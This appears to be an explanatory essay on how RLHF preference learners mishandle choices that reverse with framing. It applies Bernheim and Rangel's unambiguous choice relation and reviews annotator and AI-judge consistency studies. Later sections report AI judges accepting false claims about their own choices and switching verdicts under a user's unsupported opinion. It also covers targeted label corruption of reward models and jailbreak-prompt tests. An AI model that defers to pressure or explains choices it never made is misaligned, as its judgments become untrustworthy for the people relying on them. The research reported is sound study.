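# Learning preferences from choices that change with the framing, and acting on an incomplete ranking

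## How preference learners treat choices that depend on framing

Preference learning is a way to build systems that act on what people want when nobody can write that down in advance. People compare options, a program finds a score that would account for their comparisons, and the system acts to obtain a high score. Developers of AI assistants use this method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

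A preference learner is any system that infers a reward from comparisons or other choices and then acts on it. The standard method treats a comparison between two options as evidence about the options, but the comparison often also depends on how the question is asked. Order, wording, a preselected default or the response format can reverse a choice, so the same person may be recorded as preferring x to y and also y to x. Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge what is better for people whose choices conflict in this way. A cautious rule from that field counts one option as better only if the person chooses it whatever the framing, and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. A preference learner could follow the same rule. It would then have to act on an incomplete ranking, whereas the standard method always produces a complete one.

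### From comparisons to a policy

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for training a language model on human preferences. Raters see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to give any response to a prompt a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its responses score highly. The adjusted model is the policy, the part of the system that acts. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but they extract equivalent preference relationships from the same labels, so faults in the labels affect them too.

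To get from labels to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option x a reward r(x) and makes the probability of preferring x to y depend only on the difference:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For a single pair, if x wins a share p of the labels, inverting the formula gives r(x) − r(y) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The model allows for inconsistent labels, and the more evenly they split between x and y, the closer together the two fitted rewards are.

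How to interpret inconsistent choices depends on where the inconsistency comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the usual interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each label carries the bias of a randomly drawn rater and these biases follow the same logistic distribution for every pair of responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways real data violate the model. Preferences can form a cycle, and raters can disagree with one another. Framing effects violate it even for a single rater whose preferences contain no cycle under any one wording. The standard formal set-up excludes these effects by assumption, because it gives each pair one fixed probability and treats the order of presentation as irrelevant.

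### Frames and choice reversals

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that can change the choice but that the analyst does not treat as relevant to the options' value. The idea comes from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), which calls such a feature an ancillary condition. The paper describes every choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the ancillary condition. Its examples of d include the time of choice, the label "status quo" on one option, and exposure to an arbitrary number beforehand. A choice reversal occurs when the same X leads to different choices under two conditions d′ and d″.

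The definition depends on separating the frame from the options. A critic could reject that separation by treating "trip a, picked in answer to a question about taking" and "trip a, picked in answer to a question about turning down" as two different options, in which case nobody would ever have reversed a choice. Bernheim and Rangel reply that if the description of each option included every feature of the decision, each option would appear in exactly one decision, and past choices would offer no guidance for any other.

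Bernheim and Rangel suggest distinguishing an option's features from its frame by imagining that someone else makes the decision. The colour of a car stays the same whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The wording of a question put to the buyer is part of the frame because it no longer applies when another person picks. Similarly, when an assistant books a trip, the flight and the hotel are the same whichever question the user once answered, so the wording is a frame. If the question about turning down a trip comes with new information, such as a storm warning, the user faces different prospects, and a changed answer is not a reversal. They also count hunger as part of the circumstances that bear on welfare, and so not as a frame.

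When people choose one thing in advance and another in the moment, analysts may disagree about whether to trust the calmer, earlier choice or the more immediate one. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices alone cannot settle such disputes and that analysts may reach different conclusions.

### The trip example

Suppose an assistant may book one of three trips. Trip a has great strengths and great flaws, such as a dream destination at the end of a long and expensive journey. Trip b is decent throughout, and trip c is slightly worse than b. The assistant has learned about the user from pairwise questions in two wordings. Each wording, taken alone, implies a consistent set of values:

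| Trip | "Which would you take?" | "Which would you turn down?" |
|---|---|---|
| a: great strengths, great flaws | 10 | 2 |
| b: decent throughout | 6 | 5 |
| c: slightly worse than b | 4 | 3 |

When two trips are on offer, turning one down means taking the other, so asking which to take and asking which to turn down present the same choice. Yet the user prefers a to b under the "take" wording and b to a under the "turn down" wording. The order of a and c also reverses, while b stays two units ahead of c under both wordings.

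The numbers are invented, but psychologists have observed the pattern. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, predicted that people give more weight to an option's strengths when choosing and to its flaws when rejecting. In his vacation problem, 67% of the people asked which spot they preferred picked the one with more good and more bad features, and 48% of those asked which spot to cancel picked that same one. These shares add up to 115%, but they would add up to 100% if the framing made no difference.

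Later tests of the finding have had mixed results. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, reran all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two showed his pattern, two showed the opposite, and four, including the vacation problem, showed no effect. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions were out of date because features that once read as neutral had become attractive. When they updated the features in a problem about child custody, 71% of participants awarded custody to the parent with strong pros and cons, and 57% of a separate group denied it to that parent. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, favors a rival explanation, that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection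 and so give differences between the options more weight when choosing.

Which account is right matters little for a preference learner, because even the results that went against Shafir's prediction depend on the frame. In the voting problem of the 2021 replication, 9% of participants asked to vote for a candidate chose the one with more good and bad features, but 29% of those asked to reject one kept that candidate. The trip example supposes that a single user reverses their choice, which these experiments don't show. Each participant saw only one version of a problem, so the results show only that the share of a group choosing an option changes with the question.

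### What pooling does

A standard learner keeps no record of which question produced a label. It puts all the labels for a pair together and fits one reward. To see the effect, let the user choose with a probability equal to the logistic function of the value difference divided by 3, where a larger divisor would mean noisier choices. Under the "take" wording a leads b by 4, so a wins 79% of the labels. Under the "turn down" wording a trails by 3 and wins 27%. The pooled share lies somewhere between, and running the formula backwards (now with the factor of 3) gives the fitted advantage of a:

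| Share of labels from the "take" wording | Labels that a wins | Fitted advantage of a over b | Trip the assistant prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79% | +4.0 | a |
| 90% | 74% | +3.1 | a |
| 50% | 53% | +0.4 | a |
| 10% | 32% | −2.2 | b |
| 0% | 27% | −3.0 | b |

The sign changes where about 44% of the labels come from the "take" wording, so the assistant books a different trip even though the user's dispositions are the same in every row. That proportion could arise unintentionally, from redesigning the form halfway through data collection or buying a batch of labels from a second supplier.

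In the half-and-half row, the user has a clear preference under each wording, but the two preferences point in opposite directions. The fitted advantage of 0.4 is also misleading here, because it makes the user look nearly indifferent between the trips. The pooled labels alone can't distinguish a nearly indifferent user from one whose preference reverses with the wording, because trip a wins 53% of the time in both cases.

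Using only one wording hides the problem without solving it. Christian and colleagues note that raters usually have to say which response is better, not which is worse. In the trip example, such a data set corresponds to the top row. The model fits it perfectly, and no one could tell from the labels that another question would have reversed the order. The same researchers used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "what is the best thing ever?" and "what is the worst thing ever?", and found that the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of the scores for "best". This is partly to be expected, since a fragment of computer code is a poor answer to either question, but a few answers, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both.

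Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but does not reach the reward model "hidden context". An unrecorded frame is one example. They prove that if every pair comes up equally often, a learner that pools over hidden context with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The order of a and b can therefore depend on what else is in the data. If the learner also fits the comparisons with trip c, the tipping point between a and b moves from 44% to about 47%.

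Their experiments include a real pool of this kind, the HH-RLHF data set, in which half the labels mark the more helpful of two responses and half mark the more harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts. The figure was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. Raters had good reason to answer differently here because helpfulness and harmlessness are different criteria, whereas two wordings of one question give them no such reason. The result still shows how much the mix of labels in a pool can change the learned reward.

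### Why more labels do not help

Random error, by contrast, shrinks a fitted advantage without changing its sign, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose the user answers only the "take" question and one label in five flips by accident. Trip a then wins 67% of the labels instead of 79%, and its fitted advantage falls from 4.0 to 2.2. Collecting more labels makes the sign more certain.

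More labels from a fixed mix of frames make the estimate more precise, whichever option the mix favours. With one tenth of the labels from the "take" wording, the fitted advantage of a has a standard error of about 0.6 after 100 labels and about 0.06 after 10,000. The estimate converges to −2.2, but with the opposite mix it would converge just as surely to +3.1.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also distinguishes random noise, which aggregation can handle, from the structured errors that framing produces. In one experiment, label corruption aimed at particular comparisons did far more damage than the same amount spread at random. Wording also has effects beyond the difference between choosing and rejecting. In a survey of 15 people in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), rewording two prompts without changing their meaning moved average harm ratings by 17.7 points out of 100,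 though only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a learner recovers the order of the options' average values if the disturbance from hidden context is independent and identically distributed across options. The trip example violates this condition. In an even mix of wordings, the change of wording moves a by 4 units either side of its average, but moves b and c by only half a unit. The value of an option with both great strengths and great flaws, like a, depends heavily on the wording. The researchers also prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot guarantee the right order of the averages.

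Recovering the averages would not solve the problem, because an average over frames does not describe a population the way an average over raters does. In one of the paper's examples, where the hidden context is the rater's identity, most users of a college-admissions assistant are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. It makes sense there to ask how much the information is worth across the whole population. In the trip example, the average value of a exceeds that of b once more than 43% of the labels come from the "take" wording, so which option has the higher average also depends on how the data were collected.

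### Two proposals

But trip b leads trip c by two units under both wordings, so the learner recovers that lead from b–c labels collected under any mix of the two. Bernheim and Rangel base their welfare criterion on comparisons like this one. Roughly, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. A preference learner could apply this criterion in two ways.

A preference learner could filter the data, keeping a comparison for training only if the same option wins under every frame tested. This would keep the comparison of b with c and drop both comparisons that involve a. The learner could instead keep all the labels, record the frames, and represent the reward as a set, which here would contain both columns of the table of values, unmerged. With such a set, it could act only on dominance, treating one action as better than another only if it is better under every reward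 in the set. An assistant that followed this last rule would never book c while b was available, but it could not use the rule to choose between a and b if the user left that choice to it.

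## The unambiguous choice relation

To make this welfare criterion precise, an analyst must decide which choices count and what "never" covers. For each choice situation (X, d), Bernheim and Rangel write C(X, d) for the set of options in X the person would be willing to choose under the frame d. This set usually contains one option, but several when the person would accept any of them.

C covers every situation under study, including those nobody has observed. An analyst can fill in the unobserved choices with any model that predicts choices well. Bernheim and Rangel's results do not depend on the evidence used to build the model or on its assumptions about the person's mind.

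### Which choices count

The welfare-relevant domain is the set of choice situations that the analyst counts as evidence of what is better for the chooser. It can be smaller than the set of situations that the analyst's theory covers. For example, the analyst may leave out a choice from a menu that the person misread. Bernheim and Rangel take the domain as given in their proofs, but they want analysts to state and justify any exclusion. They also warn against counting every conceivable situation, because people's choices might then conflict so often that they would offer almost no guidance.

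"Whatever the framing" therefore means "under every frame in the domain". A developer who tests two wordings learns which comparisons hold under those two, but a third could still reverse them.

The results below assume that the domain contains every finite set of options under at least one frame, and that the person is always willing to choose something. Preference learners usually violate the first assumption.

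### P* and R′

Bernheim and Rangel define two relations between options x and y:

- x R′ y if, in every situation in the domain where both are available, the person is willing to choose y only if they are also willing to choose x.
- x P* y if, in every situation in the domain where both are available, the person is not willing to choose y.

R′ means roughly "no worse than", and P*, the unambiguous choice relation, means "better than". If x P* y, then x R′ y, because someone who never chooses y never chooses it without being willing to choose x.

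To apply P* to the trips, suppose for now that the user always picks the trip with the highest value under the wording in use. When three trips are on offer, the user answers the "turn down" question repeatedly, removing one trip each time until one remains.

| Trips on offer | Choice under "take" | Choice under "turn down" |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b |
| a and c | a | c |
| b and c | b | b |
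| a, b and c | a | b |

The user chooses trip c only once, in a row where b is not on offer, so b P* c. The user sometimes picks a over b and sometimes b over a, and likewise for a and c, so P* does not rank either pair.

Two options count as equally good in Bernheim and Rangel's framework only if R′ holds in both directions, so that whenever the person is willing to choose one, they are willing to choose the other. Unranked options need not be equally good. Here a is unranked against both b and c, and if that made a exactly as good as each of them, b and c would be equally good, but b is better than c.

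The ranking depends on the domain. P* ranks a above b above c if the analyst excludes the "turn down" wording, and b above c above a if the analyst instead excludes the "take" wording. Trip b stays above c in both cases because removing situations from the domain can add rankings to P* but cannot remove any.

The "never" in the definition of P* also leaves no room for mistakes. The noisier user in the previous section picks c over b in about 34% of comparisons under either wording, and applying P* literally to those labels would rank no trips at all. A preference learner would first have to estimate which option the person tends to choose under each frame, and then apply P* to those tendencies. This requires an assumption that Bernheim and Rangel do not supply, that minority labels within a single frame are errors rather than evidence of a conflicting preference.

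### Why P* has no cycles

A welfare ranking that put x above y, y above z and z above x would be useless for choosing among the three. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 1 rules out such cycles. If at least one step in a chain x₁ R′ x₂ R′ … R′ xₙ is also a P* step, then xₙ R′ x₁ cannot hold.

To prove this, suppose the chain did close, and number the options so that the P* step runs from x₁ to x₂. Now suppose the person is offered all n options at once. They do not choose x₂, because x₁ is available. They are willing to choose x₃ only if they are willing to choose x₂, so they do not choose x₃ either. Repeating the argument eliminates every later option and finally x₁. The person would then choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption that they always choose something.

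Since every P* step is also an R′ step, P* has no cycles. Every finite set therefore contains at least one option that no other option in the set beats. Bernheim and Rangel call such an option a weak individual welfare optimum. Because P* has no cycles, an assistant that changed a booking only when P* favoured the new trip could never return to a trip it had already abandoned.

### Why no finer ranking respects every choice

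P* never overrules a choice within the domain, meaning that it never ranks another available option above the one the person chose. P* ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, so a single choice of y from a set containing x rules out that ranking.

An empty ranking, which leaves every pair unranked, never overrules a choice either. By Theorem 2, P* ranks the most pairs of any relation with this property. Suppose that another relation Q ranks x above y and P* does not. By the definition of P*, the person chooses y in some situation where x is available, so Q overrules that choice. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues against ranking fewer pairs than P* because a coarser criterion would disregard a choice the person makes without exception.

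Anyone who ranks a against b must therefore overrule one of the user's two answers. A developer may have good reasons to overrule the "turn down" answer, but this framework requires the developer to exclude that wording from the domain and defend the exclusion. Pooling also overrules one of the answers, depending on how often each wording appears in the data set, but doesn't require anyone to defend the choice.

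Every option the person chooses is a welfare optimum in the set they chose it from, but an option can be a welfare optimum without being chosen. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when only one other flavour is on offer but leaves without any jam when there are thirty. P* leaves "strawberry" and "no jam" unranked because the shopper has chosen each over the other. Both are therefore optima in the large display, even though the shopper never takes strawberry from it. One could argue that leaving without jam is best because the shopper chooses it there, or that strawberry is best because the shopper chooses it when the decision is less overwhelming, and the choices alone are consistent with both views.

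A simpler approach would skip rankings and call an option optimal if the person would choose it from the set under at least one frame. Bernheim and Rangel reject this because welfare analysis must also judge whether a change is an improvement when the person would choose neither the old option nor the new one. Preference learning requires such judgments too, since training can replace a bad response with a mediocre one long before it produces a good one.

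### One reward for each frame

Under two further conditions, P* takes a form that is easy to compute. Every frame must occur with every option set, and within each frame d the person's choices must maximize a utility u_d. Theorem 3 then gives:

x P* y exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every frame d

Economists call the right-hand side multi-self Pareto dominance. They imagine that each frame activates a different "self", and one option dominates another if every self prefers it. To prove the equivalence, first suppose every u_d puts x above y. Then the person never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, if x P* y, the person chooses x from the pair {x, y} under every frame, so every u_d puts x higher.

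The trip example meets both conditions, with one self for each column of values. In both columns b ranks above c, but the rank of a differs. Only the order within each column matters, so multiplying one column by 100 would leave P* unchanged. This theorem supports the proposal to represent the reward as a set with one member for each frame.

A learner can sometimes cover infinitely many frames by checking two. Bernheim and Rangel consider a person who values a bundle of two goods at u(g) + d·v(h), where g and h are the amounts and d depends on an arbitrary number the person has just seen. The difference in value between two bundles is linear in d, so a bundle that is better at both the lowest and highest levels of d is better at every level in between. A developer could use this shortcut only after establishing that the frame's effect is this regular.

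Some frames cannot occur with every option set. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008), who independently developed a similar framework, treat a preselected default as a frame. If the default must be one of the options on offer, then "a is the default" cannot occur with the set {b, c}. Bernheim and Rangel's definition of P* still applies in such a case, but Theorem 3 does not.

Talking about selves is also only a convenience. Bernheim stresses that P* depends only on choices, so it does not aggregate conflicting preferences. Two psychological theories could attribute quite different inner preferences to a person and still predict the same choices. A method that aggregated those preferences might give different advice under the two theories, but P* would be the same under both.

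### What goes wrong with pairs alone

Theorem 3 requires consistent choices within each frame. To show what can happen otherwise, Bernheim and Rangel give an example with three options and no frames at all:

| Options on offer | Choice |
|---|---|
| x and y | x |
| y and z | y |
| x and z | z |
| x, y and z | x |

Here x P* y and y P* z, but x and z are unranked because the person chooses z from the pair and x from the full set. P* is therefore not transitive. It still identifies x as the only optimum among the three, because x beats y and y beats z.

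Without the last row, the person never chooses y over x, z over y or x over z, so P* forms a cycle and every option in the full set appears to have a better one. Theorem 1 no longer applies because the domain no longer contains every finite set. Its proof relied on a choice from all the options at once, which the remaining data don't include.

A sensible person could choose this way. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a traveller who first eliminates any hotel with fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose that hotel y eliminates hotel z, and that the complicated rule favours x over y and z over x. The traveller then makes exactly the choices in the table, picking z when only x and z are on the list, but x when y is added, because y eliminates z and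 the complicated rule favours x over y.

Preference-learning data sets consist mostly of choices between two options. A learner that keeps a comparison only if the same option wins under every frame therefore computes Salant and Rubinstein's relation rather than P*. In their relation, x ranks above y if the person chooses x from the pair {x, y} under every frame. It ranks every pair that P* ranks, and may rank more because it ignores choices from larger sets. Without extra conditions it can contain cycles, as it does in the three-option example.

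A developer who fits a reward to such data can miss a cycle. If the three pairs in the example have equal numbers of labels, the Bradley–Terry model gives x, y and z the same reward, because each option wins half of its comparisons. The developer would see a three-way tie, although the person had a firm preference in every pair.

A developer who finds a cycle among the comparisons that survive filtering can use the idea in the proof of Theorem 1 to break it, by offering the person all the options in the cycle together. Whichever option the person chooses, P* can no longer rank the chosen option below its predecessor in the cycle. In the example, the choice of x removes the ranking of z above x.

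The alternative is to assume that the person follows a single ordering within each frame. The Salant–Rubinstein relation then coincides with P* as long as every frame can occur with every set, and choices from pairs provide all the necessary information. The trip example satisfies this assumption, so its first three rows are enough to establish that b ranks above c and that a is unranked. Fitting a separate reward for each frame imposes the same assumption, but the fitted rewards can't be used to test it, because any list of scores produces an ordering.

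Bernheim notes that if a person has well-behaved preferences but settles for a "good enough" option whenever there are more than two, the analyst should use only choices from pairs. This argument requires evidence about how the person decides. Without that evidence, a developer who uses only pairs has excluded every choice from a longer list merely because pairs are easier to collect. For the jam shopper, comparisons from small displays would rank strawberry above no jam, and the data would omit what the shopper does when faced with thirty jars.

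### Choices as guidance or as evidence

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish two interpretations of ordinary welfare economics. In the first, people have true objectives and their choices reveal them. In the second, which Bernheim and Rangel adopt, choices guide an analyst "because they are choices", whether or not a hidden utility lies behind them. The Bradley–Terry model fits the first interpretation more naturally, since it treats labels as noisy evidence of an underlying reward.

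Their main reason is that choices that violate the usual axioms fit many accounts of a person's objectives, with no way to tell which is right. Bernheim gives the example of a person who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. The person splits it to avoid guilt, but might be happiest if someone else made the decision to give them the whole prize. No choice could reveal this, because any choice that lets the person pick the unequal division also makes them responsible for it. An assistant acting for this person would face the same difficulty, since a division the assistant imposed might not produce the guilt that shaped the person's choices.

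Defining welfare through choice avoids having to identify the hidden utility, but it requires a reason to respect choice. Bernheim offers several. If someone always picks A over B, and nobody can get them to pick B without misleading, confusing or coercing them, then we can reasonably presume that A is better for them. He concedes that this presumption rests largely on introspection. A libertarian can instead regard self-determination as a right, whether or not it makes people happier.

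Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about equating choice with well-being, which they regard as independent in principle. They imagine a person who, through some mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks whatever makes them least happy. This person is perfectly consistent, so P* ranks every pair backwards, and testing more frames would not expose the fault. In another of their examples, which testing more frames would expose, someone choosing between two candidates ignores the contents of the files and takes whichever is on top. Reversing the pile reverses the choice, and P* then leaves the candidates unranked.

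Agreement across frames thus protects against influences that vary between frames, but not against influences common to all of them. Someone who treats choices as evidence of a hidden reward has to assume that no such common bias exists. Bernheim and Rangel can define P* without that assumption, but the reader still has to accept that a person who chooses consistently but is unhappy is better off with what they choose, unless there are grounds to exclude those choices from the domain.

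### The objection from inconsistent choosers

P* gives the most guidance about people who choose consistently, for whom the standard method already works. It was devised for people whose choices depend on the frame, but it may leave their important comparisons unranked. The trip assistant's user presumably cares more about the choice between a and b than about the minor difference between b and c.

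Bernheim and Rangel reply that the ambiguity is real. When choices conflict and the analyst has no grounds to prefer one frame to another, the evidence does not support a complete ranking. They recommend that the analyst report only the preferences that can be inferred from the choices and leave the rest open. They add that people's choices, though imperfect, usually have considerable structure, and P* preserves the part that does not conflict.

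The reply is convincing for the trips, where nothing favours either wording. It is weaker when the pattern of reversals contains information. Salant and Rubinstein describe a consumer who multiplies each product's weight by the number of advertisements for it and picks the product with the highest result. If p has weight 3 and q has weight 2, the consumer picks p when each has one advertisement. With a second advertisement for q, the scores are 3 and 4, and the consumer picks q. Enough advertising can make any product win, so P* does not rank any of them. Yet an analyst who recorded the advertising and knew the rule could recover the weights from the point where the choice switches.

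The weights might reflect only how memorable each brand is, not what is good for the consumer. An analyst can still use the extra knowledge in Bernheim and Rangel's framework by arguing that only choices under equal advertising should count, in which case P* ranks p above q, but has to defend that restriction with something other than the choices themselves. Without such a defence, how much P* leaves unranked depends on how often choices reverse. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* approaches the standard ranking as the inconsistencies become small, but they acknowledge that it can be extremely coarse when the conflicts are severe.

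## How much comparison data changes with the frame

People and AI judges contradict themselves even when the question stays the same, so counting reversals between frames is not enough to show how much comparison data changes with the frame.

### Separating the frame from chance

Suppose someone picks x over y with probability p under one frame and q under another, and the answers are independent. Two answers under different frames disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers under the same frame disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first frame and 2q(1 − q) for the second. The cross-frame rate minus the average of the two same-frame rates is (p − q)², which is the part of the disagreement that the frame causes.

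For the noisy user of the trip assistant, the rates are:

| Pair | Disagreement between wordings | Average disagreement within a wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 63% | 36% | 27 points |
| b and c | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

A developer who asked about b and c once in each wording would see the answer reverse 45% of the time, even though the wording has no effect on that choice. The developer would have to ask twice in the same wording to learn that chance alone produces the same rate.

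A developer can also compare the shares p and q directly. This is more sensitive, since a change from 60% to 50% adds only one percentage point to the disagreement rate. But when the shares come from many people, they can stay the same even though the wording pushes some people towards x and others towards y. To detect this, the developer needs repeated answers from the same people, far enough apart that they don't just remember what they said. Most of the recent studies lack such repeats.

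### Ratings from human annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed two data sets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rate AI responses within conversations, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a user's request is. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

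Neither figure measures how often a frame changes a judgment. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same response, so the annotator may have had good reason to give different ratings in the other 71. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a far larger pool of pairs, the PRISM rate was 55%. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs involve requests that the researchers considered unequally harmful, so a 15-point difference was often correct.

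In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were identical. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases are closer to random inconsistency than to framing, although the earlier part of the conversation may have differed. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of them as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. They classify another 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The researchers relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content. Because they selected the 44 cases for their large differences, the cases cannot show how often annotators repeat a rating accurately.

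PluriHarms comes closer to a test of framing, because it contains three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Annotators | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
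| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the security request, more than a fifth of annotators changed their ratings by over 30 points between wordings, yet the average rating barely changed. Either random inconsistency or a wording that alarms some people and reassures others would produce this pattern. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the data cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

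The reactor request is better evidence of a frame effect, because random inconsistency would not lower the average by 15 points. But the first wording asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximize power output. Someone could reasonably consider the first more dangerous, in which case the researchers changed the option as well as the frame. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

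Even the 15-point shift does not change the order of the three averages. The reactor request ranks above the security request, and the security request above the Goldman Sachs one, whichever wordings are compared. A change in ratings affects a learner that uses only comparisons if it reverses the order of two requests, and these averages are too far apart for that. Individual annotators may still have ranked the requests differently under different wordings.

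The team's survey of 15 people adds little evidence. It reports that rewording moved average harm ratings by 17.7 points, but also that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed their ratings by 15 points or more on either pair of prompts. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even if those two had moved 60 points on both pairs, the other 13 would have had to average 11 points in the same direction. One of the pairs was the security request, whose average rating shifted by only 1.1 points among the 90 annotators in PluriHarms.

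Ghafouri and colleagues also report that excluding highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests. They use a different measure of inconsistency here: the spread of an annotator's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, divided by the spread expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones would look inconsistent on this measure. The result shows that the verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but not that framing is responsible.

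### Whether annotators notice a swapped answer

Having annotators review their labels would avoid the expense of repeating questions, but the first experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* suggests they would catch few unreliable ones. The experiment concerns choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome does not match one's own choice.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did. In 42 cases, the justification drew on the content of the swapped response. In 69, it drew on the response the person had actually chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to trace to either.

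This experiment suggests that asking annotators to confirm or explain a recorded label would miss most errors, at least when the page displays only one response. It does not measure choice reversals, since nobody compared the same pair twice. The participants made their choices before the swap, so the swap did not affect those choices. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%, so many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between.

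The second experiment ran a similar test on 15 AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of human annotators. After a judge chose one response, it was calmly told that it had chosen the other and asked to explain why. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. In these trials, the judge's first answer, including the reasoning, was still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only the choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, but only four of the 15 judges showed a significant increase.

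Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message stated the judge's choice correctly but called the other response "much better", the median judge switched in 91% of trials. Whether this is a framing effect depends on the judge's task. The user's opinion is relevant evidence if the judge is supposed to predict what this user prefers, but an unsupported opinion should make little difference if the judge is supposed to assess accuracy.

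### Why structured corruption does more harm

In the third experiment, the researcher swapped some of the labels in the HH-RLHF data set and trained reward models on the result. The smaller of the two models tested gave these results, where a reversed preference is one that differs from the preference of a model trained on the original labels:

| Labels swapped | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
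| 30%, the pairs with the largest reward differences | 23% |
| 30%, the pairs with the smallest reward differences | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Swapping half the labels at random removes all the information in them. Swapping 30% did nearly as much damage when the swapped labels belonged to the closest pairs.

Averaging explains part of this. When labels are flipped at random, most labels for every kind of pair stay correct. If all the flips fall on one kind of pair, the labels for that kind are wrong and the model learns the reverse preference. But the same should then happen with the clearest pairs, and swapping those did little more harm than random swapping. *Aligning to Illusions* attributes the difference to close pairs having more influence on what a reward model learns, but the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

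The result matters for framing because frames probably reverse close comparisons most easily. In the second experiment, judges were more likely to accept a false attribution when their original preference was weak. The researcher inferred that a preference was weak when it disagreed with the human label. The damage is also easy to miss, since randomly swapping 30% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 4.5 percentage points. But the researcher chose these swap rates, so they don't measure how many labels framing corrupts.

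### Repeated verdicts from AI judges

AI judges make it easier to separate framing from chance, because a researcher can repeat a question many times and the judge keeps no memory of its earlier answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, this way. Each model compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. The inconsistency was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions.

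Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so these rates may reflect both answer order and chance. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible, reduced the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Random word choice therefore caused most of GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency and a little under half of GPT-4.1-mini's.

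Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, "A", on 21 of the 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily happen by chance. The count of 21 is weaker evidence of order bias than it appears, because the paper uses "A" both for the answer in first position and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. If "A" always meant GPT-4o-mini's answer, shuffling would have balanced its position, and the count would be little evidence of order bias. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge's preference for its own model's writing might explain part of the result.

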